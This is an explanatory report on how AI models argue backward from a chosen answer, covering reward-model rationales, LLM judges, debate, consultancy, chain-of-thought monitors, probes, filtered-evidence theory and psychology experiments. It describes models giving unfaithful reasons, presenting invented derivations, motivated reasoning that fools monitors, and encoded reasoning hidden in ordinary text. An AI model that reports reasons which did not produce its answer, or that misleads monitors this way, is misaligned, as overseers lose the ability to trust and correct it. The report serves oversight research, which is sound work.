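# Conclusion-first justification in AI oversight: how often models argue backward from a chosen answer, how to detect it, and which training rewards it

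## What is conclusion-first justification, and where does it arise in AI oversight?

Conclusion-first justification means settling on a conclusion and then coming up with reasons for it. People do this fairly often, and AI systems can do it too. This matters because many methods of AI oversight (checking and correcting AI systems) treat the reasons a system writes as evidence about its answer, and reasons written to fit an answer are weaker evidence than they seem.

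*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One reply sympathizes and lists a few things that might help the user recover. Another explains that the amygdala is involved and tells the user to practice more. A reward model, which scores replies during another model's training, correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but the justification it generates is that the reply uses a bulleted list and is easier to scan. In the paper's reference judgment, the reply is better because of its empathy.

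The model could have produced this same rationale in two different ways. The bullet points may have tipped the verdict, in which case the rationale is an accurate report of a poor reason. Or something in the model's computation may have responded to the kindness of the reply, and the model mentioned bullet points only because evaluations often do. In that case, the verdict had a good basis, but the rationale is a false account of it.

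### The oversight schemes and where reasons enter them

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The model learns to do this through training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, rather than from rules that people write. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the developers of the Claude models do not understand how the models do most of what they do. The intermediate numbers in the computation are called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from them.

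A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad more than as a narrative. Overseers still often read it as a narrative. A monitor, usually a second model, checks the chain for signs of bad behavior.

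Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between replies and train a reward model to predict them. Third, they sample new replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores. Stated reasons matter in the second step, because a rater who cannot check an answer has little to judge it by except the accompanying explanation.

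A conventional reward model outputs a single number without reasons, so it can reward length or formatting without anyone noticing. A generative reward model writes a rationale as well as a verdict. Developers hope that writing the rationale will improve the verdict and make it easier to inspect. But *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) surveys recent work finding that a model can prefer the right response and still give an unreliable rationale.

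An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade an output or compare several, usually with a stated reason. It differs from a generative reward model mainly in how it is used, and Lambert treats both under one heading. Researchers use LLM judges to score benchmarks and compare systems. An auditor checking whether a verdict depended on quality or on something irrelevant will naturally start with the stated reason.

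In debate, two models argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge relies almost entirely on the debaters' stated reasons. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with a judge who saw the debaters' arguments but not their private thinking. In the main experiments, as in earlier ones, the researchers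 also assigned each debater its answer, so the debaters started with a conclusion and then argued for it.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent, and a judge questions it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had the same model argue for a true statement in one run and for its false alternative in another, which is a nearly pure case of conclusion-first justification. Kenton and colleagues use consultancy to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. In everyday use, though, the model has usually picked its answer itself, a variant that Kenton and colleagues call open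 consultancy.

In self-critique, a model writes a criticism of its own answer for a person or a later training step to use. Irving and colleagues had already imagined a system that would both answer questions and point out flaws in its answers. Here the criticism serves as the stated reasons, and its value depends on whether it tests the answer or defends it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between a critic that works as a verifier and one that works as an advocate.

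### Order of writing, pre-commitment, rationalization and motivated reasoning

The unlucky presenter can serve for all four of these. Suppose an LLM judge compares the two replies and picks the sympathetic one.

The order of writing is only the order in which the verdict and the reasons appear in the output. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), the judges filled in a field for the selected response and then a field for the reason. A sentence written after the verdict cannot have helped to produce it, but the consideration it describes could already have influenced the verdict. For example, when someone asks Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is, it can answer "Austin" without writing any steps. Researchers at Anthropic found a representation of Texas active on the way to that answer, and when they swapped in California, the output changed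 to Sacramento. A judge could likewise register the kindness of a reply internally, output its pick, and then accurately give kindness as the reason.

Pre-commitment is a state of the model in which its final answer is determined before it writes its reasoning. A pre-committed judge model may still compare the replies carefully and give its verdict last, but it would have picked the same reply whatever the comparison contained. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to look for this state. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. They averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the averages as a direction. On new questions, the position of the activations along that direction often predicted the final answer.

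Pre-commitment is not necessarily a fault. Cox and colleagues note that if the model already has the right answer, deriving it again from scratch wastes computation. Pre-commitment is also not always conclusion-first justification. If the judge reached its verdict because of kindness before writing anything, and then writes about kindness, it did weigh the reasons before concluding, though not in writing.

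A judge rationalizes when the reasons it gives did not produce its conclusion. Suppose the sympathetic reply was labeled "written by an expert" and the label decided the verdict, but the judge cites empathy in its rationale. Such a label is a cue, meaning input that should not affect the answer and that experimenters add to test whether it does. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits to having used it. The acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the cue. Marioriyad and colleagues compare it with the share of verdicts that change when they swap the labels between the two responses. Many changed verdicts and few acknowledgments suggest rationalization.

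A judge's failure to mention a cue doesn't by itself prove that the cue influenced its choice, since the judge might have picked the same reply anyway. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) therefore ask a model each question with and without a hint, and separate answers that switched to the hinted option from answers that already matched it without the hint.

A rationalization can be a good argument for a true conclusion. The sympathetic reply is kinder, regardless of the label's effect. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such cases in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They added the correct answer to the text of each problem and trained a model to write out a full, verified derivation anyway. The derivation and the answer are both correct, but by design the answer does not depend on the derivation.

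In motivated reasoning, a wanted conclusion biases which evidence the reasoner seeks, weighs or mentions. A model doesn't need to have desires for this to happen; training or the prompt only has to push its output toward one conclusion regardless of the evidence. For example, a model judging two replies might be pushed toward the sympathetic one, search it for merits and the other for faults, and accurately report how it used each finding. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) borrow the term "motivated reasoning" from the psychologist Ziva Kunda and argue that a chain of thought could be a perfect record of the reasoning and still mislead a monitor if the reasoning itself was motivated. They trained small models toward one behavior and then gave them written principles that called for the opposite. One chain of thought defended writing a racist essay on the grounds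 that it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Mirtaheri and Belkin use "motivated reasoning" for a model that rationalizes a pre-determined answer, so their term combines three of the four properties. Cox and colleagues use "post-hoc reasoning" for what this report calls pre-commitment. Liu and colleagues use the same phrase for reasoning that was unnecessary for reaching the answer, and they distinguish it from two other defects of chains of thought. In encoded reasoning, ordinary-looking text carries hidden information. In internalized reasoning, the written steps are filler and the actual reasoning happens in the activations. A model can have either of these two defects without arguing for a fixed conclusion.

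### Faithful explanations and sound ones

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer, whether or not they are good reasons. A justification is sound if its reasons are true and support the conclusion, regardless of what produced that conclusion. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing the two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) add plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful or sound.

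Reasons can be unsound in several ways. Some are false, as when Cox and colleagues altered a model's activations to push it toward a wrong answer and it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others are true but do not justify the conclusion. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also requires a rationale to cover the most important considerations, since it can be entirely true and still overlook them. The sympathetic reply does have bullet points, and they may even make it easier to read, but citing them overlooks what matters most.

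Three of the examples below come from Anthropic's study of Claude's internal computation. The fourth is the judge from the opening case, if we assume that the bullet points changed its verdict.

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Claude finds the square root of 0.64 by way of the square root of 64, and writes that step down. | A judge picks a reply because of its bullet points, and gives them as the reason. |
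| **Unfaithful** | Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, and explains the sum by carrying the 1. | Claude gets a wrong hint on a hard math problem, works backward from it, and presents the invented steps as a derivation. |

The distinctions in the table are less sharp in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness will probably never be found and that researchers should measure faithfulness by degrees.

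An overseer who has only the text can at best tell sound reasons from unsound ones. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 is correct arithmetic, so reading it won't show that Claude did something else. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. RLHF raters and the judge in a consultancy also have only the text, and they catch unsound reasons only where they know enough to do so. A conventional reward model trained on the raters' preferences can learn their mistakes along with their judgment.

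A chain-of-thought monitor has the same limits, and reading the reasoning can make its judgments worse. Howe and Carroll found cases in which a small monitor correctly flagged a violation when given only the final answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. A more capable monitor was fooled in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

Debate makes unsound reasons more likely to be caught, because the opponent gains by exposing them. It does not distinguish faithful reasons from unfaithful ones, but arguably it does not have to, since the judge is trying to find the right answer, not how a debater reached it. Self-critique can also expose an unsound step if the criticism really tests it. However, it cannot establish that the original explanation was faithful, because we do not know how the model produced the criticism either.

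Sun and colleagues show algebraically that a generative reward model trained only on verdicts gets no signal about any of the four cells. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, and earns 1 if the verdict matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Averaged over everything the judge might write, the reward equals the probability of a correct verdict, and the rationale drops out of the expression. Lai and colleagues also compare each rationale with a reference rationale, which can identify cases in the unsound column. But a judge that picked the reply for its bullet points and wrote about empathy would still pass their check.

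Cue experiments have the opposite strengths. An experimenter can swap a label and check whether the verdict changes, which can reveal that an LLM judge's stated reasons did not determine its verdict, even if those reasons are excellent. But these experiments do not screen out poor reasons that the judge discloses, so a judge that says it prefers a reply because an expert wrote it still counts as faithful. Probes can add evidence about what the text leaves out, if researchers can access the model's activations.

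A one-sided case can pass most of these checks, since every reason in it may be true, relevant and an actual influence on the verdict, while facts that count against the verdict are left out. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to supply those facts. Sun and colleagues try to detect such omissions by having a separate model list the issues that matter in a comparison, without access to the rationale or the verdict. They then score how much of that list the rationale addresses.

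## Is an argument built backward from its conclusion still evidence?

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a case built backward can consist entirely of true statements and still reveal almost nothing about its conclusion. In his example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Various signs hint at which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a "clever arguer", who first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. The arguer then lists signs that favor box B above that line and leaves out the ones that favor box A.

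Nothing the arguer adds above the bottom line can change which box holds the diamond or which box that line names, so the line is exactly as likely to be right as it was when the rest of the page was blank. It mainly shows who paid more. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a curious inquirer, who lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. Different signs would have led to a different number, so the number carries information about the boxes.

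A conclusion written first can still be evidence. Yudkowsky allows that owners who expect a strong case might bid more, and then the winning bid would be some evidence of where the diamond is. Likewise, an answer that a language model reaches by a reliable internal process is good evidence, even if the model invents the derivation it writes down.

But the signs on the arguer's list are true, and a blue stamp does make a diamond more likely. If the reader has to update on every true sign, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the reader believe anything. Yudkowsky's solution, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), is that the reader learns both that box B has a blue stamp and that someone following a particular rule chose to mention it. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* page defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

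The same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails, by two to one in either case. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before looking, the odds are now 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails.

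### Does it matter where an argument came from?

Someone who rejects a claim because of its origins commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Boudry traces the term to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, and discusses the argument that smoking bans are suspect because Nazi Germany had one. Overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful, so the history is irrelevant. Klement explains the usual view that a statement's truth depends on its content, not on who makes it or why.

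The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis (2016) consider a similar defense of rationalization, though they don't accept it. On this view, it doesn't matter if the structure of benzene came to a chemist in a dream, as long as the chemist can defend it to other chemists afterward. Criticism will separate good arguments from bad ones, whatever led people to make them.

Yudkowsky replies in *The Genetic Fallacy* that the causes of a belief determine how reliable it is. People who cannot work through a chess position trust a move by the computer Deep Blue because they understand how the program searches for moves. Klement also accepts some reasoning from origins, and thinks it is much more likely to be sound when it counts in favor of a belief than when it counts against one. This seems right for the clever arguer, because learning about the payment removes a reason to believe that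 the diamond is in box B but gives no reason to believe that it is in box A.

The two sides of this dispute have different readers in mind. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they merely assert their claims, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both then present full technical cases, and the listener can follow them and finds that the references check out, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears. In the notation of probability theory,

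P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument).

Once a reader fully knows an argument, the speaker's expertise adds no information. The same reasoning applies to the speaker's motives, but it requires that the reader can judge every step and that the argument includes everything that bears on the conclusion.

If a mathematical proof has true premises and every step is valid, no fact that the author left out can make its conclusion false. One commenter on *The Bottom Line* points out that a clever arguer cannot sabotage a rigorous proof that a machine can verify. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is similarly harmless because anyone can redo the sum.

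The list of signs about box B fails the second requirement. The reader may be able to confirm the blue stamp, but can't tell which signs the arguer omitted. Most reasons overseers read, such as a judge's rationale for preferring one reply to another, are closer to this list than to a proof. Yudkowsky concedes that, in practice, readers always rely on the author to some extent, partly because a better-informed author is more likely to know of any counterevidence.

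Dismissing every argument from an interested party would be a mistake. Yudkowsky calls that a "Fully General Counterargument", since it works equally well against anything one would rather not believe. A reader who already knows the best arguments for box A has no reason to think that the arguer is hiding more of them, so the blue stamp still counts as evidence for that reader.

### Having good reasons and believing because of them

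Epistemologists distinguish between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. They call the second the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a well-known case by Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. All the available evidence indicates that he committed the first seven, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer, who has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, reads in them that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, and believes it. The lawyer then finds a complicated but correct line of reasoning that proves the same thing. But the murders are so gruesome that everyone, including the lawyer, badly wants to believe that the culprit has been found, and only faith in the cards is strong enough to sustain the lawyer's belief against that desire.

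Lehrer thought that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed. He thought that if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer neither knows nor justifiably believes that the client is innocent. Philosophers have developed competing theories of what it takes to base a belief on a reason, partly in response to this case. Causal theories require the reason to produce or sustain the belief. On doxastic theories, it is enough for the person to believe the reason is a good one, so many sincere rationalizers would count as believing for the reasons they give.

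Who is right matters much less for a jury. Jurors who can follow the complicated reasoning can base their own belief on it, so the cards don't matter. But if they can't follow it and are swayed by the lawyer's confidence, they are relying on the cards without knowing it. Liu and colleagues trained models to write out derivations of answers the models had already been given, which puts those models in much the same position as the lawyer. A reader has good grounds for the answer after checking one of these derivations, but not after merely seeing that the model appears to have worked it out.

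*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes another account, in which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. Rationalizers tend to fail this test. Schwitzgebel and Ellis expect that when a rationalizer's reason is refuted, they will keep the belief and look for a new reason.

When people hide the real basis for a belief behind reasons they found afterward, the belief becomes harder to criticize. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of someone who thinks the stock market will rise tomorrow because a man on television said so. A critic can see that this is a poor basis for the belief without knowing what the market will do. If the believer cites a respectable-looking reason instead, the critic can dispute only the forecast. The believer also loses the chance to notice the poor basis and is likely to end up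 overconfident.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis grant that a community may gain from having passionate defenders of many positions. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold, for related reasons, that arguing works best in groups. But Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that criticism would eliminate only the bad arguments. The quality of a philosophical argument is hard to judge, and if most of the rationalizers favor the same conclusions, their errors will not cancel out.

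### A worked example

The value of selected evidence depends on how the advocate selected it. Suppose a reader considers two possible answers to a question, A and B, equally likely. There are ten items of evidence, and each independently points to the true answer with probability 0.6 and to the false one with probability 0.4. An advocate for A looks at all ten and shows the reader three that point to A.

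A naive reader treats these as three items drawn at random. Each item is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to point to A if A is true as if B is true. This number is the item's likelihood ratio. The ratios of independent items multiply, so three items give 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, which raises the reader's confidence in A from 50% to 77%.

However, the advocate could have made the same presentation whenever at least three of the ten items pointed to A. That is all the reader has learned, and it was likely either way:

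P(at least 3 | A true) = 1 − (0.4¹⁰ + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ + 45 × 0.6² × 0.4⁸) ≈ 0.988

P(at least 3 | B true) = 1 − (0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸) ≈ 0.833

The terms in parentheses are the chances of finding zero, one or two such items. The likelihood ratio is 0.988/0.833 ≈ 1.19, so the reader should raise their estimate only to 54%. Even this small shift depends on the possibility that the advocate would fail to find three items, in which case the reader's estimate should fall to about 7%. With twenty items to choose from, failure is so unlikely that showing three gives a ratio of 1.004, which is almost no evidence.

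The reader can learn more from the advocate by asking for more supporting items. If the advocate can show six out of ten, the likelihood ratio is 3.8 and the reader should move to 79%. A naive reader would move to 92%.

| How the reader comes to see the items | Likelihood ratio for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Three items drawn at random, all pointing to A | 3.4 | 77% |
| A's advocate picks three that point to A | 1.19 | 54% |
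| Two opposed advocates pick three each | 1 | 50% |
| The reader sees all ten, and six point to A | 2.25 | 69% |
| The advocate studies all ten, sides with the majority, then picks three | 2.75 | 73% |

When two opposed advocates each show three items, the reader learns only that between three and seven of the ten point to A. By symmetry, this is equally likely whichever answer is true, so the ratio is exactly 1, even if the actual split is seven to three. The exchange helps only when one side has fewer than three items to show. If B's advocate can find only two, the reader can infer that the other eight point to A, and the ratio rises to 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4.

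In the last row, the advocate flips a coin if the items are evenly split. This advocate ends up on the true side 73% of the time, so a reader who learns which side it took should be 73% confident in that side. The three items it shows then add no information, because the majority side always has at least three. An AI consultant that chooses its own answer before writing its reasons may resemble this advocate, in that its choice is informative. One that writes reasons for an assigned answer resembles the advocate in the second row, whose conclusion is uninformative.

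These figures assume that the reader knows the advocate's rule and that the choice among the favorable items carries no further information. Real readers must guess the rule. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* argues that filtered evidence causes mathematical problems even for the standard Bayesian treatment.

### When a skeptical reader can recover the truth

Economists have studied when readers can get the whole truth from people who want to mislead them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who earns more when a buyer purchases more. The salesman can conceal any of several pieces of data about the product's quality, but cannot misreport them. Milgrom proves that, in equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

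The usual intuition for this is called unraveling. Suppose buyers assume that a silent salesman's product is of average quality. Salesmen with better products then speak up, and the average quality among the silent ones falls. Buyers lower their estimate, so the best of the remaining salesmen now have a reason to speak, and this repeats until only the worst have nothing to gain by speaking.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter and, he notes, essentially the same as one by Sanford Grossman. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot overestimate quality on average, so the buyer's estimate must match the full-disclosure estimate every time.

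In the ten-item example, suppose A's advocate can now show as many items as it likes, and the skeptical reader assumes that anything missing points to B. An advocate with six favorable items will show all six, since holding one back would only weaken its case. The reader infers that the other four point to B and arrives at a ratio of 2.25, the same as if all ten had been shown. If the advocate stops after three, the reader's confidence in A falls to 16%. Yudkowsky describes the same pattern in the comments on his essay, saying that the reader's confidence should rise as the clever arguer keeps adding points, then drop sharply at the word "Therefore".

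The result needs strong assumptions:

- The reader can verify each item. Milgrom suggests product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws.
- The reader can tell when something is missing. As Milgrom points out, the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reader who doesn't know that there are ten items can't infer anything from seeing six.
- The reader knows what the advocate wants. Otherwise a missing item could point either way.
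- The advocate has room to show everything. Milgrom also analyzes a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. There is then an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favorable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. When every item shown is simply favorable, that assumption rules nothing out, and the reader is back at 54%.

Competition can make up for some of what the reader lacks. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated reader who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competing advocates. Competition is not generally enough for a less capable reader, but it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. With no limit on length, A's advocate shows six items and B's shows four. A reader who just counts them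 gets the right ratio without knowing how many items there were or what either advocate wanted. The key condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize it, is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Two advocates who both favor A would not meet this condition.

Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but warns that many real questions have more than two sides. The arguers also need enough space. In the ten-item example, two arguers who can show only three items each may leave the reader where they started. AI debates with short statements could have this problem. Adding advocates does not always help. Kartik argues in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, extra senders can leave the receiver worse off, because each may disclose less when others disclose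 more.

All of these results also depend on advocates being unable to lie easily. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on two well-informed opponents when misreporting is burdensome enough to deter them, but that in many situations it is not. In the ten-item example, an advocate who can freely invent items can always show six, and a reader who cannot check them learns nothing from the number shown.

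## What does research on people show about reasoning toward a chosen conclusion?

Unlike the clever arguer with the two boxes, who picks evidence on purpose, most people who reason toward a chosen conclusion don't seem to know they are doing it. Psychologists have therefore had to test for it indirectly. Some of their experiments concern rationalization and others motivated reasoning, and the evidence for rationalization has held up better.

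### Explaining a choice after making it

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for reasons, people cited differences in quality, and nobody mentioned position. In the terms used for AI systems, position was the cue and the acknowledgment rate was zero. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

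A high acknowledgment rate would not have proved that people knew what had influenced them. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Across eight questions, memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters brought up the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number actually influenced. This ratio ranged from 0% to 244% across the eight targets, so for some targets far more students acknowledged the cue than it had probably affected.

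Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their decisions by applying general theories about what usually causes what, without consulting any memory of how they decided. Their best evidence comes from observers who only read a description of an experiment. For example, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. Participants insisted that the other people had made no difference, and observers who read about the experiments also predicted no difference. If participants had special access to their own reasoning, their reports should have been more accurate than the observers' guesses.

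Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations partly because they expected people to be wrong about them, but their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stockings experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper who says the last pair felt softer might be right that it felt softer and that this led to the choice, without knowing why it felt softer.

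The stockings experiment also compares groups, so it cannot show that any particular shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%). Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

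Independent raters found that people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some of the reasons could not have produced the original choice. For example, one person who had picked a blond woman gave dark hair as a reason. Other reasons clearly came from the original choice, such as a smile that the swapped-in face did not have. The researchers call the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found it with jam and tea, where participants detected at most a third of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found it in people who compare AI replies.

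Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, that people usually invent the reasons they give, even for choices they really made. Their experiment doesn't establish this. People handed the photograph they didn't choose may be describing what they like about it because they have to justify a choice they never made, which people holding the photograph they chose don't have to do.

Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that people usually reach a moral judgment through quick intuition and construct the reasoning afterward, a view he calls the social intuitionist model. Haidt opens with a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They then cite dangers the story has already ruled out, and keep their judgment as each reason fails. Haidt does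 think reasons can change other people's intuitions, which is the social part of the model.

Cordelia Fine, in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, objects that reasoning can sometimes interrupt an automatic judgment. She adds that an intuition may result from earlier reasoning that has become automatic. Someone with such an intuition might give reasons only after judging, yet still cite the ones that originally convinced them. So the order in which a person judges and explains is as weak a sign of rationalization as the order in which an AI judge writes its verdict and reasons.

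### Demanding more from unwelcome evidence

The people choosing stockings had no stake in which pair was best. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) gave their participants a stake by telling them that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The Decision Science News post *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the experiment. Participants put saliva on a test strip and waited. The researchers had told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. This was bad news for participants who thought green meant they were healthy, and they waited longer before accepting the result.

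In the other experiment, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to the account that Decision Science News quotes, they stopped after a few cards if they disliked him, but kept going if they liked him, hoping to find something nice to say.

A person can read every card fairly and still reach a biased conclusion by choosing when to stop looking. Suppose each card is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and someone stops at the first favorable one. They will find one within three cards seven times out of eight. They could then accurately report which card convinced them, but that explanation would leave out how they decided when to stop.

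The best-known experiment on how people read evidence is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). From 151 students who had filled in a survey, the researchers selected 24 strong supporters of capital punishment and 24 strong opponents. Each student read about two fabricated studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. One study followed crime rates over time and the other compared different places, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. The students then read criticisms of each study and rated both studies.

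Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online and got much the same pattern. The table gives the average ratings of how convincing each study was, on a scale from −8 to 8.

| | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, Lord and colleagues | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, Lord and colleagues | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, Guess and Coppock | 4.0 | −0.1 |
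| Opponents, Guess and Coppock | −1.5 | 0.7 |

However, people can't believe whatever they like. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want a conclusion try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it. Someone who wants to expect academic success, for example, may recall more past successes than failures. People don't realize that a different goal would have brought different memories to mind, so they keep what Kunda, following earlier researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity". They often give up the conclusion when the arguments against it are strong enough.

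If Kunda is right, a reader learns little from finding that someone's reasons sound plausible, because the reasoner has already discarded the conclusions they couldn't plausibly defend. A reader learns more by asking what the reasoner would have said if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

### Motivation or different starting beliefs?

A person may disbelieve a study because the result is unwelcome or because it conflicts with what they already know. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s were able to reinterpret all the existing evidence for motivated reasoning in the second way.

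Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make a similar criticism of two standard experimental designs. Researchers either describe identical methods as leading to a politically welcome or unwelcome result, or attribute identical information to a friendly or unfriendly source. Along with the person's motivation, both designs change other things that affect reasoning, such as how well the information fits the person's prior beliefs. *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) adds that when new evidence contradicts much of what someone knows, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable.

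Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and thinks that any given study has an even chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and a flawed one is no better than a coin flip. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a study is sound, given its result:

P(sound | finds deterrence) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

P(sound | finds no deterrence) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

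This reader wants only the truth, but rates the unwelcome study much lower. The study still lowers the reader's confidence in deterrence from 90% to 75%, and a second study that finds deterrence then brings it back to 90%. So the unequal ratings in the table do not demonstrate motivated reasoning. This account would not as easily explain why people became more extreme after reading one study on each side.

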